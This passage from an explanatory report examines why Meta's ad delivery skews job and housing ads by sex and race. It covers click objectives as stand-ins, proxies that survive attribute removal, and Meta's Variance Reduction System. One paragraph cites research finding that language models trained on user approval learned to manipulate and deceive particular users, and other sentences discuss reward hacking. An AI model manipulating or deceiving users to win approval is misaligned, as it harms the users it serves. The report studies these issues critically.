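*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses a much broader definition. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it, a stand-in objective is hackable if it ever ranks a truly worse course of action above a better one. A click objective does this when it ranks an audience of 100 men above an even split, so skewed delivery is reward hacking under this definition. But almost any simplified objective is hackable, including clicks on shoe ads. *Correlated Proxies*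 (2024) calls the condition for avoiding hackability "clearly too restrictive" and suggests that a good definition should set a minimum for true performance. With such a minimum, the same click objective could be acceptable for shoe ads but not for job ads.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A similar failure occurred in American health care, where researchers could see the software's objective as well as its results. Many hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complex health problems get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign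 of great need.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the top 5% of patients by predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in the scheme, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

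Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how much this mattered. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, still without race, changing only what each model predicted.

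| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but the group then accounted for less of the total spending. That would matter to an insurer whose main aim was to control costs.

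The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with a combination of cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The health-care case closely resembles that of job ads, in that the software could predict its target well and still serve one group badly, because the target was a convenient stand-in for something else. But the health-care program was much easier to fix, because hospitals already had records of patients' illnesses that developers could use as a better target. Platforms have no comparable record of which users would have wanted a job whose ad they never saw. The health-care case is also less clearly one of reuse, since the whole industry had chosen cost as its target for this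 purpose.

### Helpful chatbots as tutors

Some recent work on AI tutors describes a closer case of reuse. Developers train chatbots to answer questions directly, which is what most users want, but a student learning algebra may need a hint instead. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) write that optimising models for direct answers often undermines teaching, because good teachers sometimes hold answers back. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) report that models trained to be helpful tend to give away solutions too early.

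Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues responded by changing the objective. They trained a fairly small model on simulated lessons and rewarded it both for good teaching and for the student's success in solving the problem. An adjustable weight balanced the two rewards, much as λ balances clicks and access. By varying the weight, they could map how much of one aim the tutor had to give up for the other. A platform could map the same kind of trade-off for job ads if it had a usable measure of access.

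### Revenue as the real aim

Meta earns money from ads, not from fair access to jobs, so a critic could call the skew an ordinary conflict of interest. Economists study such conflicts as principal–agent problems, in which one party acts for another but has its own aims. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a badly specified AI objective to an incomplete contract, since neither can spell out everything the people involved care about.

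The conflict is real, but it can't fully explain the skew. A public job centre with no interest in profit could produce the same skew if it ranked vacancies on its own website by predicted clicks, because the comparison between 6 clicks and 5 doesn't depend on who earns money from them. The conflict better explains why Meta kept the objective. The company had little commercial reason to look for harm to people who weren't its paying customers.

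The objection does show that whether an objective fits depends on whose aims it is judged by. The click objective may have suited job ads, judged by revenue alone, until the lawsuits began. It fits badly by the standards of job seekers, discrimination law, and any employer who wanted to reach everyone in the area. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also count the values of other people a system affects.

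### A missing constraint

A platform could keep maximising clicks and only add a limit on the gap between men and women. In the warehouse example, this is nearly the same as giving access a weight in the objective. Allowing no gap produces an audience of 50 men and 50 women, and so does weighting access at more than a tenth of a click per percentage point. *AI Finds A Way* notes that the line between a faulty reward and a missing constraint is fuzzy, because the two together define the task.

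Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot in their model does no harm if it holds every omitted feature constant while it pursues its objective. They also point out that this is hard without a full list of those features. Someone has to know that access matters for job ads before they can write a rule to protect it, and a platform that reuses its shoe-ad objective has skipped the step of identifying what else matters.

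Limiting the gap between the numbers of men and women shown a job ad would also leave part of the problem in place. Within each group, the software would still show the ad to the people most likely to click, so it would miss the women who scroll past such ads out of habit.

### The advertiser's request for clicks

Platforms can also reply that they only did what the employer asked. Imana and colleagues take this reply seriously because an employer who asks for responses has, perhaps unknowingly, asked for a skewed audience if people in different groups respond differently to ads. But the employer chose from a list that the platform wrote, and none of the goals on it concerns access. The platform also controls how its software carries out the request. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms may have a duty to prevent the skew or to stop offering such goals for job ads. A request for responses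 can't explain all of the skew, since some remained when the researchers asked Facebook only for reach.

Employers want clicks because they can lead to applications, and applications because they can lead to hires. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an abstract case, unrelated to advertising, in which a system is rewarded for intermediate steps. In its example, even a small reward for an intermediate step leads the system to stay at that step and never reach the goal. Ad software can't get stuck in exactly this way, but an employer who pays for clicks may well get more clicks and fewer applicants.

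### Flaws in the original domain

The engagement objective may be unsound for shoe ads too. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that hurried clicks are an imperfect guide to what people value, whatever the subject. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) raises a similar concern and offers news publishers a way to add aims such as diversity to recommendations built for engagement.

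Researchers have extended this criticism to chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained on simulated user approval could target particular users with harmful behaviour, and linked this to the record of engagement-driven recommendations. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the same record to warn developers against judging chatbots by engagement or continued use alone. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that compete for customers, votes or attention.

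The criticism weakens any claim that engagement works well everywhere except in job and housing ads. It is less of a problem for the premise about consumer goods, which requires only that people lose little when they don't see a shoe ad. Most complaints about social media concern what people do see, such as clickbait or false news. Those harms leave some trace in the platform's data, because users can hide a post, report it or spend less time on the site. A woman who never sees the warehouse ad can't react to it in any of these ways, so the software gets no signal that it should have shown her the ad.

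## Why does removing protected attributes leave the skew in place?

For several years, Facebook responded to complaints about job and housing ads by taking information away from advertisers and, later, from one of its own tools. These are called input-side fixes because they restrict what an advertiser may choose or what a model may use, but leave the software to pick an audience as before. They made it much harder for an employer or landlord to exclude people on purpose, but did little about skew because the software can pick much the same audience from the remaining information.

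### From exclusion menus to special ad categories

In October 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters. It excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people, and Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. The reporters had placed the ad in Facebook's housing categories, though ProPublica later clarified that it wasn't for an actual home. The test showed that Facebook would approve such an exclusion, but it didn't show whether landlords were using it.

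Facebook replied that "ethnic affinity" was not the same as race, which it didn't ask users about. It assigned the label based on the pages and posts they liked. The label was therefore already a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Newspapers were familiar with proxies. The *New York Times*, which agreed to screen its housing ads after a lawsuit in 1989, used software to flag phrases such as "near churches" for a person to check.

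In November 2016, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity to target or hide housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). The US Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022) alleges that a year later Facebook was still approving rental ads that excluded the same groups, now labeled "multicultural affinity". Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook then switched off the option to exclude those groups from any ad until it could prevent misuse. But the complaint also alleges that in early 2018 Facebook approved housing ads that excluded all women, all men, or parents of toddlers.

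Civil-rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions between 2016 and 2018, and Facebook settled all of them in March 2019. Under the terms described in the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States would have to use a separate portal that didn't allow targeting by age, sex, multicultural affinity or ZIP code. Facebook also cut the interests available to these advertisers from several thousand to a few hundred, ProPublica reported, and paid about $5 million, mostly towards legal costs.

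The ban on ZIP codes shows that the negotiators considered proxies. Many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so an advertiser can use a ZIP code to select people by race. Critics had objected to some of the interest categories because they could also serve as proxies. For example, a landlord could exclude many disabled people by excluding those interested in wheelchair ramps.

These rules became Meta's special ad categories, which advertisers in the United States have had to declare since December 2019. Meta extended the categories to Canada in 2020 and Europe in 2021, and uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for undeclared ads.

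### Special Ad Audiences

The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An employer could upload a list of its current staff, and Facebook would build a much larger audience of people who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook agreed that the tool would no longer consider age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code, or whether a user was interested in men or women. Facebook called the restricted version Special Ad Audiences.

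The restricted tool could still use a person's profession and field of study. If an employer uploaded a list of nurses, the tool could look for other people who had studied nursing, and most of them would be women.

Facebook kept the unrestricted tool for other kinds of ads, so researchers could compare the same system with and without the protected attributes. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) took lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, choosing the mix of sexes or ages on each list. They gave every list to both tools, and each tool returned an audience of about 2.3 million users, or 1% of the US population. They then ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and recorded who saw it.

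| People on the uploaded list | Share of viewers from the same group, unrestricted tool | Share of viewers from the same group, restricted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men only | over 99% | over 95% |
| Aged 18–24 only | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Aged 35–44 only | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| Aged 65 or over only | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Removing sex barely changed the results for sex. Removing age barely affected the youngest group but diluted the older ones. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the restricted audiences "almost as biased" by age, which seems a little strong for people over 65. For the group aged 35 to 44, much of the lost share went to people aged 25 to 34, so the audience was still far from a cross-section of adults.

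Delivery affected these figures too. When the uploaded list was half men, about 70% of the people who saw the unrestricted tool's ad were men. But both tools' ads went through the same delivery system, so delivery doesn't explain why their results were so similar.

To study race, the researchers used Facebook's estimates of audience size. They uploaded a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina and recorded Facebook's estimate of how many people in the state the resulting audience would reach. They then excluded a separate list of 900,000 Black voters. The drop in the estimate showed how many of those voters were in the audience. They did the same with 900,000 white voters and repeated the process starting from 10,000 white voters.

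| People on the uploaded list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Unrestricted | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Restricted | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Unrestricted | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Restricted | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The restricted tool was no less skewed by race. When given a list of Black voters, it was about five times as likely to include someone from the Black reference list as someone from the white one, compared with about four times for the unrestricted tool. In a 2022 version of the paper, Sapiezynski and colleagues report repeating the test with 20 lists for each race. The two tools did not differ significantly for white lists, and the restricted tool was slightly more skewed for Black lists. Most people in these audiences were on neither reference list, so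 the result is only suggestive about the audiences as a whole.

The researchers also simulated an employer, Facebook, looking for people like its existing staff. They uploaded every combination of two to five letters followed by "@fb.com", more than 12 million addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they showed a job ad to the restricted tool's audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook reported that 63% of its staff were men, so the tool may have exaggerated the existing imbalance, although the matched accounts may not have been typical of the workforce.

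Finally, the researchers showed different job ads to the audience built from random phone numbers. Men made up 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% of those who saw one for supermarket jobs. Delivery was skewed even though the audience had a fair mix of men and women.

Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they don't believe Facebook built the tool wrongly or broke the settlement, since it had removed the attributes it promised to remove.

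### Why Meta withdrew the tool

Special Ad Audiences lasted about three years. Meta stopped advertisers from creating new ones in its main ad-buying tool on 25 August 2022, and said it would pause any remaining ads that used them from 12 October (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*). Its settlement with the Justice Department that June required this only for housing ads, but Meta chose to extend it to job and credit ads.

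Austin (2022) gave Meta's reason in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, calling the tool "an early way to address concerns" and saying the company would move on to newer methods. The US Department of Justice's complaint cited the audit's figures for the men-only list and alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected characteristics would not be enough. If that is true, some employees expected the fix to fall short before the company agreed to it. No court tested the allegation, because the two sides announced their settlement on the day the department sued.

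### How a proxy works

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see the warehouse ad, and 30% of the men and 5% of the women follow a Facebook page about trucks. Followers click on the ad 10% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time, regardless of sex. The company can afford to show the ad to 350 people, once each.

To get the most clicks, the software shows the ad to everyone who follows the page, which means 300 men and 50 women:

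men's share of the audience = 300 / (300 + 50) = 86%

The software never used anyone's sex. Giving it that information would change nothing, because men and women who follow the page are equally likely to click.

| What the software uses | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-following and sex | 300 | 50 | 35 |
| Page-following only | 300 | 50 | 35 |
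| Sex only | 350 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Neither, so it picks at random | 175 | 175 | 11.9 |

Removing sex from the data helps if the software has no other information about people, as the last two rows show, but an ad platform has much more. Removing page-following as well would end the skew in this example, but it would also lose about two-thirds of the clicks.

In practice it would be hard to find everything that needs removing, because weak clues add up. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have a certain habit. Someone who guesses a person's sex from that habit will be right only 60% of the time. With 11 such habits, choosing the sex that most of them suggest gives the right answer 75% of the time, and with 101 habits about 98% of the time. This assumes that the habits are unrelated among men and among women. Real habits overlap, so the clues add up more slowly, but Meta's models can draw on thousands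 of a person's past actions.

The software gives weight to whatever habits predict clicks. If those habits are more common among men, the audience will be mostly men, even if the software never infers anyone's sex as a separate step.

This is also a problem for rules that check a model's inputs one at a time. In August 2019, the US housing department proposed protecting companies from some disparate-impact claims if their models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected attributes. None of the 101 habits is a close proxy for sex, yet together they identify it almost perfectly. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed the proposal was flawed.

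### Fairness through unawareness

Computer scientists had described this weakness years before the settlement. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) criticised what they called "fairness through blindness", the idea that a system is fair if it ignores attributes such as race and sex. Other researchers call it fairness through unawareness.

Their example came from Facebook. They wrote that deleting the profile fields for a user's sex and for whether the user is interested in men or women would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay. An earlier study had predicted whether a man was gay from the stated preferences of his male friends. When a system draws on months or years of online activity, traces of a protected attribute may be spread throughout the record, or "embedded holographically in the history", and the people who run the system may not know they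 are there.

Dwork and colleagues describe redlining as an older form of the same problem. Lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or mostly people of colour, so a person's address served as a proxy for their race. The lenders presumably intended this, but an ad model can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Their alternative was individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, a rule Kim and colleagues later relaxed. In the example above, a woman who doesn't follow the truck page may be just as suited to warehouse work as a man who does. The system can't learn that from clicks, so someone who understands the job, and how men's and women's habits differ, has to build it into the rule's measure of similarity. This is the "awareness" in the paper's title.

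Ignoring a protected attribute doesn't guarantee fairness, but the audit's results for older users suggest that it can help somewhat when the attribute is harder to infer from the remaining data.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Even if Meta removed every trace of sex from its predictions about the warehouse ad, women might still see the ad less often than men, because it competes with other ads. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that two advertisers who each bid fairly can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same space.

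For example, a man and a woman are equally suited to the warehouse job, and the employer bids for each of them half the time. A shop that sells household goods bids for the woman 80% of the time and for the man 20% of the time, because she buys more of what it sells. Each advertiser treats people alike if they are alike in the way that matters to its own business. If the shop wins whenever both advertisers bid, and their bids are independent, then:

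chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − chance that the shop bids) × chance that the employer bids

This is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, for the man and 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, for the woman. If the platform tossed a coin whenever both advertisers bid, the figures would be 45% and 30%, which are closer but still unequal. The theorem covers any rule for choosing between the two ads.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately can't show whether the whole is fair. They cite Lambrecht and Tucker's study of the science careers ad as evidence that the problem is real.

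One proposed remedy is to choose an advertiser at random, without looking at who the user is, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. In this example, if each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, the man and the woman each see the job ad 25% of the time. But the ad space stays empty more often, because the chosen advertiser may not want to reach that user. The share of empty spaces rises from 40% to 65% for the man and from 10% to 35% for the woman.

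A platform that depends on advertising revenue would not accept that willingly, and users might not benefit either. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports that when competition differs between users, no method can guarantee both fairness within every category of ad and a good overall result. In some constructed examples, requiring fairness in every category leaves all users worse off.

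### Why an employer can't correct the skew

Dwork and Ilvento also show the reverse, that parts which look unfair can combine into a fair whole. For example, a job ad shown only to women looks discriminatory on its own, but running it alongside an equal campaign for men may be the simplest way to reach both groups.

In the truck-page example, the warehouse company could pay to show the ad to 175 men and 175 women. The software would choose 175 men who follow the page, all 50 women who follow it and 125 other women, for an expected 25 clicks. That is ten fewer than the skewed audience would produce, but more than twice as many as a random audience would.

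Meta's special ad category rules require the audience for every job ad to include all genders. Meta also bans bid multipliers for these ads, so advertisers can't use them to bid more for some people than for others.

The rule is reasonable because Meta can't easily tell whether an employer that buys a campaign for men will also buy one for women. But an employer who notices the skew can't target ads by sex to correct it, while the delivery software can still produce it from proxies. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* notes that a system can equalise outcomes by deliberately treating groups differently. Only Meta can now do that with job ads on its platforms.

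### The end of easy exclusion

Before the settlement, an employer could hide a job ad from every woman on Facebook with one setting. Many employers used options like this. ProPublica collected ads from readers and found dozens of job ads that excluded women, workers over 40 or other protected groups. It had also found job ads from Uber and Verizon Wireless that excluded people by age and sex. In 2017, Facebook's vice president of ads defended age targeting for jobs as "an accepted industry practice".

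Removing those options was worth doing, even though it didn't remove the skew. When an employer excluded women, no woman could see the ad, however interested she was. Skewed delivery usually still shows the ad to some women, and even the lumber ads in North Carolina reached a few.

The US Department of Justice alleged that in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads using options that Facebook said it had removed. The settlement did partly protect people who aren't shown a housing ad, because Facebook agreed to publish a searchable page of all current housing ads, which helps those who are already looking for a flat and know the page exists.

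The 2019 settlement did not require Facebook to change how it chose who in the eligible audience saw an ad, according to the ACLU summary, though the company agreed to study bias in its algorithms with outside experts. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledged that concerns had shifted from targeting to delivery.

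## What happens when the platform corrects who sees the ad?

After years of fixes to its ad system's inputs, Meta tried correcting the output by measuring who sees an ad while it runs and adjusting delivery towards a target. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) does this for housing ads in the United States, and Meta has chosen to apply it to job and credit ads too. In outside tests, VRS made the racial mix of an ad's viewers more even, but the ad reached fewer people for the same money.

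### The terms of the settlement

A federal court approved Meta's settlement with the US government on 27 June 2022, six days after the government sued the company over its housing ads. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. Meta takes in about that much advertising revenue every 15 seconds at its 2026 rate.

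Meta's more demanding obligation was to build a system that would make the people who see a housing ad more closely match its eligible audience by sex and estimated race. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that Meta had built this Variance Reduction System (VRS) and that the two sides had agreed on targets for it. A court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026, the first time the company's ad targeting and delivery had been under court supervision.

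### How the VRS measures skew

The system's baseline is the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that an ad's eligible audience received in the past 30 days. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an ad for a flat. If the men saw 40 ads each in those 30 days and the women saw 60 each, women received 60,000 of the 100,000 impressions. Their eligible ratio is 60%, although they make up half of the eligible audience.

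The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. Meta's engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ratios into a single measure:

variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to close the gap, not the statistical measure of spread. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad with an eligible ratio of 50% for each sex that delivers 40% of its impressions to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. With the same eligible ratio, the 2019 lumber ads, whose audience was more than 90% male, would have had a variance above 0.4.

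Meta takes a user's sex from their profile. It doesn't ask users their race, so it uses census figures to estimate it from surname and ZIP code as Black, Hispanic, white or other. Some of these estimates are wrong. Meta also adds random noise to the counts and updates them only after a batch of impressions, to make it harder to work out any one person's group from a change in the totals.

The formula can miss the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose Hispanic people have an eligible ratio of 10%, and an ad for a flat reaches none of them because all their impressions go to white people. The variance is again ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, the same as for a 40/60 split between men and women.

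### How the VRS changes the bids

When an eligible person opens Instagram, a model called the controller receives a set of numbers that summarises the person's past activity. It also receives the direction of the ad's skew, meaning which groups have had too few impressions so far and which too many. In the first version that Meta tested, the controller then either raised the ad's bid or left it alone. In the second version, it either raised the bid or lowered it. The adjusted bid enters the usual auction:

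total value = bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality score

In the invented auction at the start of this account, neighbour A saw an ad for running shoes because it was worth 3.5 cents and the warehouse ad only 2.4 cents. If A belongs to a group that has seen too little of the warehouse ad, a multiplier of 1.6 raises that ad's value to 2.0 × 1.6 + 0.4, or 3.6 cents, and A sees it. If neighbour B belongs to a group that has seen too much of it, a multiplier of 0.2 cuts its value from 6.4 cents to 6.0 × 0.2 + 0.4, or 1.6 cents, and B sees the shoe ad, worth 1.9 cents, instead.

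Those multipliers are also invented, but Timmaraju and colleagues explain how they set the real ones. The upward multiplier is large enough to move a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one is strong enough to move it to the bottom about 85% of the time. With these settings, the VRS is much better at keeping the ad from being shown to one person than at getting it shown to another.

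The controller never receives anyone's sex or race. Meta trains it on simulated auctions in which bids go up at random, and gives it a score after each batch of impressions. If women have had too few impressions, and 60 of the next 100 go to women, the score is 60 − 40, or 20. The controller isn't told which 60 people were women, but over many batches it can learn which patterns of activity tend to raise the score, and so which people are likely to be women. The VRS therefore corrects the skew by using proxies, which also helped to cause it. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* that if the VRS succeeds, the result is the same as if it had used sex and race directly.

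Meta uses one controller for sex and another for race, and each has one vote on whether to raise the bid for showing someone an ad. If the votes tie, the bid doesn't go up. When an ad has reached too many men and too few Black people, the race controller votes to raise the bid for a Black man and the sex controller votes against it, so the bid for him doesn't go up.

In a two-week live test, Meta counted how many housing ads had a variance above 10%, both with the VRS and in a control group without it. The table shows the reduction, along with results from an earlier simulation.

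| Version of the VRS | Test | Fall in ads above 10%, by sex | Fall in ads above 10%, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | Simulation | 84% | 51% |
| Raises and lowers bids | Simulation | 92% | 68% |
| Raises bids only | Live | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | Live | 76% | 54% |

The version that also lowers bids did better on variance in both tests. But lowering bids can improve an ad's score without the ad reaching more people in the group it had been missing.

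### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement requires only a minimum share of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10%, and a smaller share to stay within 5%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count. Meta had to meet the final targets by the end of 2023.

| Measure | Required share of ads with 300+ impressions | Required share of ads with 1,000+ impressions |
|---|---|---|
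| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta sends Guidehouse the potential and actual impressions by group and its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse repeats the calculation and checks whether the share of ads that pass meets the targets.

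Guidehouse's check can catch arithmetic mistakes, but it is weak protection against wrong data. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse has no privileged access to Meta's systems, doesn't run test ads, and receives no cost data. Meta also only estimates the potential impressions, using a target sample of 6,000 eligible users.

### An independent test

To find out how the VRS affects real ads, Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each of six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on. They couldn't use actual housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them and may reject any left undeclared, so there would have been no copy without the VRS to compare.

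The researchers built audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours with clicks as its objective. The six ads, two attributes (race and sex) and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, it was below 5% with the VRS. Variance by sex needed much less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of those 18 pairs even without the VRS.

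These figures depend on an eligible ratio that only Meta knows. The researchers estimated it at 42% Black and 58% white by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This is somewhat circular, because ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to accounts were 43% Black and 57% white. This is close to the estimate, so the drop in variance is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

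The copies with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people in a given group rose by 12.02%. If the warehouse company had the same drop in reach, its budget would reach about 13,500 people instead of 15,000.

The auction may explain this. In the example above, the VRS gave up an impression for neighbour B, where the strongest rival ad was worth 1.9 cents, and bought one for neighbour A, where it was worth 3.5 cents. Impressions that an ad would normally lose tend to cost more, and under Meta's design the advertiser pays the difference.

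The researchers also compared reach within each group for the hair product ad, which went mostly to Black users without the VRS. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when the VRS was on. This is levelling down, which makes groups equal by giving the better-served group less while the other gains nothing. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach and the other didn't gain as much.

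Six comparisons of one cheap ad are a small sample. The two copies of each ad also had to run on different sets of voters to keep them from competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed within a pair. The VRS took a few hours to start working, so a month-long campaign might turn out differently from a one-day campaign. The overall fall in reach is better supported because it comes from all 36 pairs.

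### Weaker correction for job and credit ads

Meta says that job and credit ads go through the same system as housing ads, but no settlement requires them to meet the housing targets. Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad under each category in turn and ran each version three times.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
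| Not declared, so no VRS | 60–65% |

The versions declared as employment or credit had a variance of 13 to 18% from the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. All of them missed the threshold, which the same ad met comfortably when the researchers declared it as housing.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one ad, which had nothing to do with jobs. But the declaration changed while the ad, the budget and the kind of audience stayed the same, so Meta most likely corrects job and credit ads much less strongly. The old audits of American job ads may therefore be less out of date than the existence of the VRS suggests, at least for race.

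### What the target leaves out

Imana and colleagues also criticise the target itself, first because it counts impressions instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

The table applies this to an ad with an eligible ratio of 50% for each sex. Before any correction, the ad reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and each person sees it once.

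| What the platform does | Men reached | Women reached | Impressions, men and women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 and 4,000 | 10% |
| Reaches 2,000 more women | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 and 6,000 | 0% |
| Shows the ad again to 2,000 of the same women | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 and 6,000 | 0% |
| Stops showing it to 2,000 of the men | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 and 4,000 | 0% |

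All three corrections meet the target perfectly, but only the first helps any woman who hadn't seen the ad. The last is levelling down, which the settlement allows. The 10% threshold would be met even without a correction.

Timmaraju and colleagues write that they designed the system around impressions because the fairness requirements for housing ads were expressed in those terms. This is a reasonable explanation from engineers who had to meet a legal target, though Meta was also a party to the agreement that set that target.

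Another weakness is that every ad counts equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Only 81% of the larger housing ads must be within 10% on race, so Meta may choose which 19% to leave uncorrected. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. The 5% threshold for race exempts 39% of ads, and the largest 39% of the political ads had 90.3% of the impressions.

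Housing ads may be less concentrated among a few large advertisers than political ads are, although the researchers cite data from Meta that suggest a similar pattern. They say Meta could exempt its biggest customers and still pass, but they don't claim that it does. They suggest setting separate targets for small and large campaigns.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for legal advocates from the American non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the VRS doesn't protect people who face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. Suppose an eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen the ad.

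### Why levelling down can be the cheapest way to comply

Outsiders can't experiment with Meta's own software, so Baumann and colleagues simulated a simple platform instead. It has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a job ad that pays only for clicks. Most people almost never click and a few are very likely to, with an average of about 4.8%. The platform shows someone the job ad when the expected payment beats the best alternative:

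payment per click × chance of a click > value of the best other ad

Suppose men and women are equally likely to click on a job ad overall, and each click pays the platform 20 cents. The best other ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 10 cents when shown to a woman, because other advertisers are more eager to reach women. The platform then shows the job ad to a man if his chance of clicking is above 3/20, or 15%, but to a woman only if hers is above 10/20, or 50%.

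Now suppose the platform must show the ad to equal numbers of men and women. It needs the same cut-off for both, and it earns most by setting this where one man and one woman together bring in just as much as the two ads they would otherwise see:

20p + 20p = 3 + 10, so p = 32.5%

The table shows how many people see the job ad under this rule, given the researchers' spread of click rates. In the second row, competition to reach women is much stronger.

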